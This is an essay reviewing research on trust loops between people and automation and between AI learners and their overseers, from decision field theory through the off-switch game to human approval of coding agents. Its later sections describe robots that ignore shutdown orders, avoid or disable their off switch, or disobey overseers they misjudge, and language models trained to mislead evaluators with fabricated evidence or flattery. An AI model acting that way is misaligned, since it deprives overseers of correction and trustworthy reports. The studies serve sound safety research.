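*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models this loop mathematically. Decision field theory treats a choice as a preference that builds up over time until it crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended it to a series of choices in which each one affects the information available for the next.

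The operator has a belief about how capable the automation is. If the operator can currently observe the automation's performance, the belief moves towards the truth:

new belief = old belief + (actual capability − old belief) / b₁

Otherwise it drifts back towards what the operator believed at the start:

new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / b₀

The first equation is the app's update rule with 1/b₁ in place of k. A clear display has a b₁ near 1, so the operator quickly sees what has changed. When b₀ is large, the belief stays close to its latest value while the operator has no information.

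Trust follows belief with a delay:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × new belief + random variation

The setting s determines how much new information counts. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own manual skill in the same way. The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches to manual control when this preference falls below −θ, switches to automation when it rises above θ, and otherwise stays in the current mode.

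To see how the delays add up, suppose b₁ is 2, s is 0.5, and the automation's capability drops from 1 to 0.5. Without random variation, trust falls to 0.88 after one step, only a quarter of the way to 0.5, and then to 0.75, 0.66 and 0.59.

The most important distinction in the model is whether the operator can always see how well the automation works or only while using it. Air traffic controllers can watch how a radar performs even when they don't accept its information, but someone who wants to know whether a photocopier's automatic sorter works has to use it. The first equation for belief always applies to the radar. It applies to the sorter only while the sorter is in use, and the second equation applies when the person sorts by hand.

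Suppose an operator's belief about a machine's capability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after a fault. Engineers then repair the machine, restoring its capability to 0.9. If the operator can always observe the machine and b₁ is 2, the belief recovers to 0.83 within three steps. If the operator has switched to manual control and can't observe the machine, and b₀ is 50, the belief reaches only 0.34 in that time and takes about 35 steps to recover halfway.

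Even this slow recovery happens only because the operator's belief drifts back to where it started, not because of the repair. If the operator had been sceptical from the beginning, the drift would never restore their trust. The model's prediction of how long disuse lasts therefore depends heavily on its assumption about how people's old opinions change without new evidence.

Gao and Lee compared their model with an earlier experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant using automatic control, manual control or a combination. The experimenters introduced faults in one kind of control and later in the other, and made them larger over the trials. Half the participants heard sounds linked to the plant's state, and the others heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much people relied on the automation across the four conditions.

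The thresholds were essential to this fit. People nearly always stayed in one mode for a whole four-minute trial. With θ at zero, simulated operators switched modes constantly and the fit fell to 6%. With θ too high, they never changed their first choice and the fit fell to 4%.

The evidence for the delays is much weaker. In the condition Gao and Lee used to explore the settings, the model accounted for 79% of the variance. It accounted for 80% when belief followed the truth immediately, and 77% when trust followed belief immediately. Gao and Lee had also chosen some settings by searching for values that fitted these same data, so the results show that the model can describe the operators' behaviour, but not that it could have predicted it.

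The experiment also doesn't test the contrast between the radar and the sorter. Every trial began under automatic control, so participants always saw the automation operate. Gao and Lee treated the automation as always observable and manual control as observable only when used. In one condition, people's self-confidence rose considerably when they took over during automation faults, as one would expect if they learned about their own skill only by using it.

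Gao and Lee then used simulations to compare automation that operators could always observe with automation they could observe only by using it. Both types outperformed manual control except during faults, and the simulated operators abandoned both in the same way when faults occurred. Their behavior differed only after the automation had recovered. Operators who could always observe it noticed the improvement and came back sooner, while the others tended to stay with manual control.

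Gao and Lee suggest that this might explain why earlier experiments conflict. When automation that controlled a pump became more reliable, trust in it didn't fully recover, whereas in other studies people went back to the automation without delay. The explanation is plausible, but those experiments also differed in other ways.

Making automation more visible doesn't always improve people's choices. In Gao and Lee's *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance* (2006), 24 engineering students forecast demand for a product with the help of two statistical models that were equally reliable overall. The students could consult only one model per trial. After each trial, half of them also saw a forecast that another user had supposedly chosen, which gave them information about the model they hadn't picked. This information had no significant effect on how often students chose the model that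 was more reliable under the current conditions, which they did about 66% of the time overall. When demand was changing sharply, it initially made them follow the models' forecasts less, apparently because they noticed the bad forecasts more than the good ones.

First impressions also had a lasting effect. Average trust in one of the models was 6.6 out of 10 when the other model failed first, but 4.9 when it was the first to fail. The students' choice of which model to consult was related to their trust, but almost unrelated to which model had been more accurate on the previous trial.

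### Inertia and recovery

The idea that trust changes slowly comes largely from work by John Lee and Neville Moray in the early 1990s, also with a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four of these experiments. A fault affected operators' trust over several trials. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained between 61% and 87% of the variance in how much operators used three automatic controllers. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Operators also monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

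Lee and See describe a fault's effect on trust as exponential, with the largest effect coming immediately and the rest fading over time. If the fault is permanent, trust declines until operators understand it and learn to work around it. Trust can then recover even though the fault remains. Reliance also has inertia, because people's use of automatic control depends on their previous use as well as their current trust.

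This inertia doesn't seem to require a long memory. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) reports that Lee and Moray's model fitted no better when it included anything from before the previous trial. Old faults can still have an influence, because trust on the previous trial already reflects the trials before it. Raeth and Reising did add a longer history to their own model of fighter pilots, but based this on their reading of the literature, not new data.

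*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) explains the same behaviour without a separate quantity for trust. Its simulated operator stores each experience with the automation as a memory, then predicts what will happen next by blending the memories that best match the current situation, with more weight on recent and frequent experiences. The resulting estimate of reliability was similar to people's ratings. On this account, an operator who stops using a machine also stops forming new memories of it, so a bad final experience could remain influential.

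Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tracked the recovery of trust in more detail. They put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car and let them watch YouTube videos. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. The researchers asked drivers eight times during the drive how much they trusted the system.

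Trust fell at once, by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, which isn't a significant difference. Among the 20 drivers with early failures, trust was rising again 10 seconds after the second failure ended and eventually recovered fully, though the recovery took longer than the decline. Drivers' attention to the road fell back as quickly as it had risen, so it had returned to its earlier level while their trust was still recovering.

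Drivers can observe this kind of automation only when it is on, so those who recovered their trust must have kept using it or switched it back on. The failures were also short, and the drive lasted only about 15 minutes. The study therefore shows that trust can recover when people return to a machine that works, but it provides no evidence about people who never go back.

Better information seems to reduce inertia. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* describes pharmacists who worked with an AI that checked pills. When the AI also displayed its uncertainty, their trust ratings depended less on their previous ratings, which suggests they paid more attention to the current case. In Gao and Lee's model, the pasteurisation plant's informative sounds had a similar effect.

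Reported trust is an imperfect guide to what people do, however. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people whether images contained more blue or more orange, then showed them an automated aid's answer and let them change their own. For 40 participants, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, and for another 40 it fell from 100% to 50%. Neither group's reported trust changed reliably, but willingness to switch to the aid's answer rose in the first group and fell in the second. The effect was modest, since neither group's trend was significant by itself. Still, researchers studying the loop through reported trust alone would have missed it.

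### When the machine does the trusting

The distinction between the radar and the photocopier sorter applies to learners. A learner can usually judge Nadia's reliability only from her answers, and it gets none if it doesn't ask her anything. Like the pilot's, its distrust can therefore block the evidence that might correct it. Some learners can get evidence about overseers they aren't currently asking, for example when several developers share annotators' records.

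A developer who drops annotators when they fall below 70% accuracy, and takes them back only if they reach 80%, also creates the kind of gap between switching off and switching on that θ creates in Gao and Lee's operators. Whether the developer uses an annotator at 75% then depends only on that annotator's history.

But designers can influence people's slow updating, thresholds and lasting first impressions only indirectly, for example with a better display. In a learner with an explicit estimate, a programmer can directly choose k, remove the thresholds, correct for difficulty, or make the learner less certain of an old estimate the longer it goes without new answers. The programmer can also choose a worse rule than any person would follow, such as a reliability score that never changes. Programmers don't have this control over estimates that a language model forms without anyone designing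 them, since there may be no single number to adjust.

The other difference is that people can react to being trusted. Lee and See point out that when two people trust each other, each is aware of the other's trust, and how each is perceived affects how they behave. They see no such symmetry between people and machines. A pump controller works equally well whether or not its operator trusts it, so A(r) would be flat if r were the operator's trust in the controller. There is no reason to expect a flat curve when a learner trusts a person.

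Experiments on trust between people partly support this. *The self-fulfilling property of trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) found strong evidence that people are more likely to honour someone's trust if they believe that person trusts them. In *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?* (2009), Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales report that people behave in an untrustworthy way when they see that little is expected of them. They suggest this is because people feel less guilty about letting down someone who expected little.

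These experiments measure people's willingness to repay trust, not their ability to tell which of two soups is better. More willing overseers might concentrate harder, but that may not help much if the options are nearly identical. The trust in these experiments also came from humans, and a machine's trust may matter less. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let participants hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another human operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' beliefs about how others saw them affected their decision to hand over control only when they thought the other party was human.

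That experiment dates from 2000, and its controller couldn't talk. Lee and See expect people to attribute intentions to machines more readily as the machines become more sophisticated and gain human traits such as speech. Nadia might well care what a chatty, attentive app thinks of her cooking, and if so, its trust in her could affect how hard she tries.

Trust could improve her judgment through practice as well as effort, and practice doesn't depend on her knowing or caring about the app's estimate of her reliability. If a low estimate leads the app to ask her only trivial questions, she may get worse at the difficult ones without learning why it stopped asking them.

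## Can a learner's distrust keep itself alive?

Suppose the dinner app now rates Nadia as a poor judge and rarely asks her anything. Its distrust is self-sealing if she is still a good judge, and self-fulfilling if it has made her a worse one. The app could find out which by asking her again. Her answers will raise its estimate of her if she is as good as ever, and confirm the low estimate if she has got worse.

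### Stopping too soon

Suppose the app tests Nadia on questions with known answers and estimates her accuracy like this:

estimate = (2 + right answers) / (3 + questions asked)

The app's estimate of Nadia's accuracy starts from a Beta(2,1) prior, so it is 2/3, or 67%, before any questions. If the estimate falls below 65%, the app never asks her again. Her true accuracy is 85%.

She has a 15% chance of getting the first question wrong. The estimate then falls to 2/4, or 50%, and the app stops. If she gets it right, the estimate rises to 75% and she gets a second question. If she gets that wrong, the estimate falls to 3/5, or 60%, and the app stops. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%. So there is a 28% chance that the app permanently stops asking an excellent judge within two questions.

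After two right answers, one mistake is no longer enough to stop the testing. Later runs of mistakes raise the total chance of stopping to about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, the testing never stops and the estimate approaches 85%. Averaged over many people exactly like Nadia, the app's final estimate is about 75%. The questions are fair and the formula is reasonable, so the bias comes entirely from the stopping rule.

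The opposite mistake doesn't last. If Lena guesses at random and gets the first few answers right, the app will keep testing her until her wrong answers bring the estimate below 65%.

The example is severe because the starting estimate is barely above the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the app would wrongly drop only 3% of people like Nadia. But it would also keep more than half of the people who are right only 60% of the time, while the stricter rule would eventually drop all of them.

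### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They suggest it explains why people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Anyone who repeats what has worked and avoids what has failed will collect more evidence about the successes, so they may never retry an option that did badly at first through bad luck.

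A learner's distrust can sustain itself even if the learner never stops asking questions completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that take smaller samples of whatever they think is worse. For example, suppose an overseer's true accuracy is 80%, and the learner starts with five questions. If the overseer gets three right, the learner asks only five more, and the overseer finishes on average with 7 out of 10, or 70%. If the overseer gets all five right, the learner asks 20 more, and the average final score is 21 out of 25, or 84%. Both first impressions were off by 20 percentage points, but the later answers corrected 16 points of the overestimate and only 10 of the underestimate.

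Denrell has also used the effect to explain discrimination and in-group bias, where people hold lasting false beliefs about others they rarely meet. A learner could form a similar belief about an annotator from an unfamiliar background who makes an early mistake.

Whether distrust lasts also depends on whether the learner keeps old evidence. In Meyer and Zwiebel's *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (2007), a decision-maker learns more with each opportunity it accepts, but each rejection resets its information to a baseline. Forgetting of this kind could end the app's distrust of Nadia, much as the drift back to initial beliefs ends the operators' distrust in Gao and Lee's model. If the app discarded her record after a while, its estimate would return to 67%, just above the threshold, and it would start asking her again.

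### Stopping can be the best policy

The app's stopping rule looks short-sighted, since it ignores what further questions might reveal. But a learner that plans ahead perfectly can also stop before learning the truth. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of prices. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand, because experiments cost money now, their benefits come later, and the seller values later profits less.

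The same reasoning applies to Nadia. Suppose that for each question, the app can ask her or consult a recipe site known to be right 65% of the time. The family's ratings show whether her answer was right. The app starts with the same belief about her as before, and values each right answer 10% less than one a step earlier. Working backwards through the possible sequences of answers shows that the best plan is to switch permanently to the site if her first answer is wrong, but to keep asking her if she gets one right and then one wrong. So at least 15% of the time, the app would drop a judge who is 85% accurate, without any error of reasoning. Given what it knew, learning more about her wasn't worth the right answers it expected to lose by doing so.

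Unless the app has another source of evidence about Nadia, this makes self-sealing distrust harder to prevent than an ordinary bug. A developer who wants the app to learn how reliable she is has to make it ask more questions than its own calculations justify.

### How distrust could make an overseer worse

The app's distrust could give Nadia less practice, and she might make less effort if her answers seem to make no difference. She could also lose context, because if she sees only an occasional menu, she may not know that the app has changed suppliers or started planning for a guest.

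A self-sealing belief can later become self-fulfilling if the overseer loses practice or context. The app might wrongly estimate her accuracy at 60% and ignore her for a year. If her accuracy has really fallen to 60% by then, a new test will seem to show that the original estimate was right.

The best evidence about effort comes from economic games. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a game in which an agent chooses how much to do for a principal, who can first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The overall effect on principals was mixed, as one would expect, because a minimum also prevents the laziest agents from doing almost nothing. FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists one later project, with four repetitions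 and an extension, which largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, though the atlas classes its outcome as mixed.

Bacharach and colleagues ran 160 plays of a trust game. In each, one player decided whether to trust another, who decided at the same time whether to honour that trust. If the second player honoured it, both gained £3. If not, the second player gained £4.50 and the first lost £3. Beforehand, the first player estimated how likely the second was to honour the trust. The second saw the average of the other first players' estimates, then guessed their own partner's estimate.

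The share of people who honoured trust rose from about 20% to 80% as these guesses rose from the lowest to the highest. But in one version of the game, the second player would receive £3 even if the first player withheld trust, so being trusted did not benefit them. In that version, believing that their partner trusted them had no significant effect.

Cause and effect might also run the other way, with people who already intended to honour trust assuming that others expect them to. Bacharach and colleagues argue that this can't explain their results, because it would produce the same pattern in every version of the game. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since the experiment did not assign beliefs at random.

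Reuben and colleagues came closer to a direct test. Their participants decided how much of $150 to return to someone who had sent them money, first without knowing what the sender expected and then after seeing the sender's prediction. The 24 people who saw a low prediction cut their average return from $53.75 to $40.63. The 28 who saw a high one raised theirs from $52.14 to $58.29, but this change was not significant. An earlier experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues found no significant correlation between senders' stated expectations and returns. Reuben and colleagues suggest that receivers in that experiment may have become suspicious because they were told that senders didn't know their expectations would be revealed.

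These experiments differ greatly from annotation. The players were choosing how generous to be, not judging anything, and in the trust games they had evidence of what others expected of them. An annotator often can't see how much weight a learner gives to an answer. If the app secretly cut Nadia's weight to a tenth, her effort wouldn't change because she wouldn't know. Distrust that she can see, such as constant test questions or a minimum score, is closer to Kosfeld and Falk's game. Even there, the experiments make a loss of effort plausible but don't show how many wrong answers it would cause. They also don't test the effects of practice or context.

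### The off-switch game

Distrust can also affect whether a learner accepts human control. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can immediately take an action whose true value to the human is U, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

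The robot should wait if that has a higher expected value than its best alternative. Let p(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. Then:

incentive to wait = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting gives the robot all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if the robot is nearly certain that its action is good.

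The paper uses the standard choice model for a human who makes mistakes, so p(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). (The paper's β is the inverse of the one here, so its 0 means perfect rationality.) Suppose the app is considering a large grocery order. It assigns an 80% chance to the order being worth 1 to the family and a 20% chance to it being worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The value of waiting for Nadia's decision depends on the app's estimate of her reliability.

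| β̂ | Value of waiting | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.76 | +0.36 |
| 1 | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

If β̂ is 0.5 or lower, the app calculates that it does better to place the order without asking Nadia. If her β is really 3, this leaves the family 0.36 worse off on average. It also gives the app no decision of hers to learn from, so its low estimate of β goes untested.

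A lower β̂ reduces the incentive, whatever the robot believes about U. Only the first term of the formula depends on β̂. With a lower β̂, the robot expects the human to be less likely to allow an action when U is positive and more likely to allow it when U is negative, and both changes reduce p(U) × U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For such a distribution, E[p(U) × U] equals μE[p(U)] + σ²E[p′(U)], where p′ is the slope of p. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ gives −μ(1 − E[p(U)]) + σ²E[p′(U)], and 1 − E[p(U)] is the probability that the human switches the robot off. The case of a negative μ works in the same way, so in general:

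incentive to wait = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot)

The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's choice did not depend on U, as when lightning hits the switch. The first term is the benefit of a choice that depends on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain about U has nothing to learn, so it should wait only if the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses this balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

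Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain, but in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. The researchers also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. If there were another, the robot might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

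### When obedience costs value

A learner can have good reason to discount a poor overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is bad.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) generalizes the case. In its model, a human gives a robot orders, and the robot uses all the orders so far to infer what the human wants. They prove that a robot that infers this optimally earns at least as much expected reward as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human never errs. When the human is less rational, the benefit of disobeying is eventually larger but takes longer to appear because the orders are poorer evidence.

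These proofs assume that the robot's model of the human is right. A wrong β̂ can change the optimal robot's choices. If β̂ is too low, for example, the robot's prior beliefs can outweigh the human's orders. A simpler robot avoids this by ignoring its prior and choosing the rewards that make the orders most probable. A wrong β̂ then only rescales the estimated rewards, so the best action stays the same. With several overseers, though, mistakes about their relative reliability would still matter.

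A robot can also disobey because its model leaves out something the human cares about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary, but still learned to outperform a blindly obedient one.

A learner could easily mistake an overseer for unreliable when its model omits something she considers. Suppose Nadia vetoes a peanut curry because a guest has an allergy, and the app's model includes only taste, cost and cooking time. The curry was the best choice on those criteria, so the app records her veto as a mistake and lowers β̂, its estimate of her reliability. Her decision does conflict with the model, but the error is in the model, which leaves out allergies.

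Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model is incomplete. With a complete model, their simpler robot should nearly always agree with a human's first order, because it has no other evidence yet. The robot can therefore obey for a trial period while calculating what share of the orders it would have followed if each had been the first. If that share is well below 100%, its model is probably missing something and it should stay obedient. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this check improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others.

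### If the learner's model is the faulty part

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot's willingness to shut down shouldn't depend on its model being correct, because people need an off switch most when something in the robot has gone wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the gamble has. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot calculates the bad outcome as +54. A robot with this error will always take the gamble, whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases, the robot takes the gamble because of the error and gets −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.9,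 so the human would do better without the robot.

Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or more. The robot assumes that the human chooses the best action over 99% of the time. But shutting down is never the best action under its faulty rewards, so it can only explain the order to shut down as one of the human's rare mistakes. A high β̂ therefore doesn't guarantee deference if the robot's model rules out the human being right.

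Carey also gives a case in which Milli and colleagues' check fails. Suppose a robot's model does not distinguish a good action from a bad one. The robot will predict the human's choices perfectly during the trial period, pass the check, and then perform the bad action every time.

*Human Control* (2023) states the necessary assumptions more explicitly than earlier work. It proves that a CIRL robot will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to, if four conditions hold. One is that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily. Another is that the robot knows everything the human has observed, which excludes cases like the allergic guest, where the overseer is useful because she knows something the learner doesn't.

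It can still be right to discount a toddler, but these objections mean that a low β̂ is weak grounds for ignoring someone if it comes from the same model that the person is trying to correct. Ignoring a competent person can also lose more than waiting for an incompetent one. Suppose the app isn't sure whether Nadia's β is 3 or she approves orders at random. Waiting is worth 0.76 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, compared with 0.40 for acting, so the app should wait if there is more than a 36% chance that she is competent. This calculation undervalues waiting, because her decision would also give the app evidence about which case is true.

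Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the robot is badly wrong. In the example with the sign error, a robot hard-coded to obey shutdown orders has an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which the human could give the order, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut itself down. A reward exactly equal to what it would otherwise have received makes its behavior depend on tiny incentives, such as whether it could use the module's hardware for something else. Carey thinks it should be possible to design a robot that has no reason to remove the module, but leaves the problem unsolved.

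## Can a learner's overtrust keep itself alive?

A learner's overtrust should be easier to discover than its distrust, because a learner that distrusts its overseer stops receiving the answers that could change its mind. But the answers an overtrusting learner receives may become less useful, because a confident learner may only ask for approval of what it has already concluded.

### From one mistake to false confidence

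Suppose the dinner app overrates Omar. His β is 1, but β̂ is 10. The overtrust can then sustain itself in four steps.

1. *The app reads a mistake as a fact.* It asks Omar which of two pies the family would enjoy more. The gap is 1, so there is a 27% chance that he picks the worse pie. If he does, an app that started with no opinion becomes 99.995% sure that the worse pie is better.
2. *It stops asking too early.* Suppose the app asks until it is 99% sure. With β̂ at 10, one answer is enough. With β̂ at 1, it would continue until one pie was five answers ahead. If Omar's slips were independent, this would take about 11 questions on average, and the app would choose the wrong pie less than 1% of the time.
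3. *It asks for confirmation.* The app proposes the worse pie for Thursday, and Omar, who is busy, taps "yes".
4. *It takes his agreement as proof.* The app is already sure about the pie, so it records his "yes" as another correct answer, and β̂ stays high.

The first two steps follow from the standard choice model, and Ghosal and colleagues' propositions about overestimating β cover them in general terms. The other two depend on the app's design. An app that chose questions only by information gain would stop asking about the pies, but many real systems do ask for approval because their developers want a person to be able to stop a bad action.

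### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose the app's proposals are right 90% of the time, and Omar accepts 95% of them regardless of quality. He and the app agree in 95% of cases, but he catches only 5% of its errors. Nine in ten of his objections are mistaken, because he rejects good and bad proposals at the same rate and there are nine times as many good ones.

His agreement therefore gives the app no information. A proposal has a 90% chance of being right both before and after he accepts it. Acceptance is evidence that a proposal is good only if the overseer accepts good proposals more often than bad ones, and the overall rate of agreement doesn't show whether he does.

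Nadia is more careful. She accepts 98% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. Suppose the app is 99% sure that each of its proposals is good, and scores each overseer by the probability it assigns to their answers.

| | Omar | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Bad proposals caught | 5% | 80% |
| True accuracy | 86% | 96% |
| Accuracy according to the app | 94% | 89% |
| Chance that an accepted proposal is right | 90% | 98% |

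The app rates Omar above Nadia because she more often rejects bad proposals in which the app has high confidence. If it then sends its proposals only to the higher-rated reviewer, Nadia will no longer see the mistakes she could have corrected.

### How the learner's outputs change the judge

Omar's habits are fixed in this example. In practice, a learner's outputs can make people worse at catching its errors, either by shifting their judgment or by making the errors harder to see.

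*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that tested whether people pick up an AI's bias. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

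Another 50 people then judged groups of faces. After each judgement, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. These figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. Those who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person also became biased, though less so.

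The network amplified the bias because its training data was noisy. People had judged the faces correctly only 63% of the time, but the training treated their answers as correct. When the researchers used correct labels and switched 3% of them to create a slight bias, the network's bias stayed at 3%. When they used random labels with the same slight bias, the network answered "more sad" every time, because always giving the more common label is the best way to match labels that contain no other information. A learner that treats an unreliable judge's answers as correct can therefore turn a slight bias into a strong one.

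People can also learn better judgment from a machine. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their own estimates by about 2 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

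The researchers also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion, which drew White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, people chose a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

In the faces experiment, one group's judgments biased the network, which then biased a second group. The researchers did not retrain the network on the second group's more biased answers, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts.

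Errors can become harder to see even if people's judgment stays the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win human approval when answering questions about long passages and when writing programs. For question answering, they tried two sources of reward, one based on judgments of similar answers and one on people's general preferences between chatbots. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after the training, without saying which were which. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and programmers had ten for each program.

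| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the higher approval. The trained model's code was harder to read, and even incorrect code could pass the simple tests that people wrote. The question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its fabricated evidence was more convincing.

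The researchers describe the misleading behaviour as unintended by developers. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct, the models' errors misled people far less often. But these are old models with about 7 billion parameters, and the reward for programming only imitated human approval, by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests.

Later work suggests the same. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, while all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common, including empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements). *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering AI replies increased people's trust in the AI and their dependence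 on it. Dohnány and colleagues propose that chatbots and vulnerable users can amplify each other's beliefs over long conversations, but their framework is theoretical.

### What people approve in practice

Coding agents, which write code and run commands for a user, provide a large record of people accepting or rejecting an AI's proposals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

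A rate this high could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that people weren't reading them. Anthropic thinks both are partly true. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

Anthropic tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers late in a session therefore accepted the dangerous command about 95% of the time, similar to Omar's acceptance rate for bad dinners.

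The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. But suppose that real users approve 97% of safe commands and refuse dangerous ones at the testers' average rate. If 1% of commands were dangerous before review, about 0.9% of approved commands would be dangerous.

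Other studies have found that people approve agents' actions without paying close attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. People explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do.

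Approval requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user approved actions automatically, which some people do to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make the effects clear, for example because a routine-looking command ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

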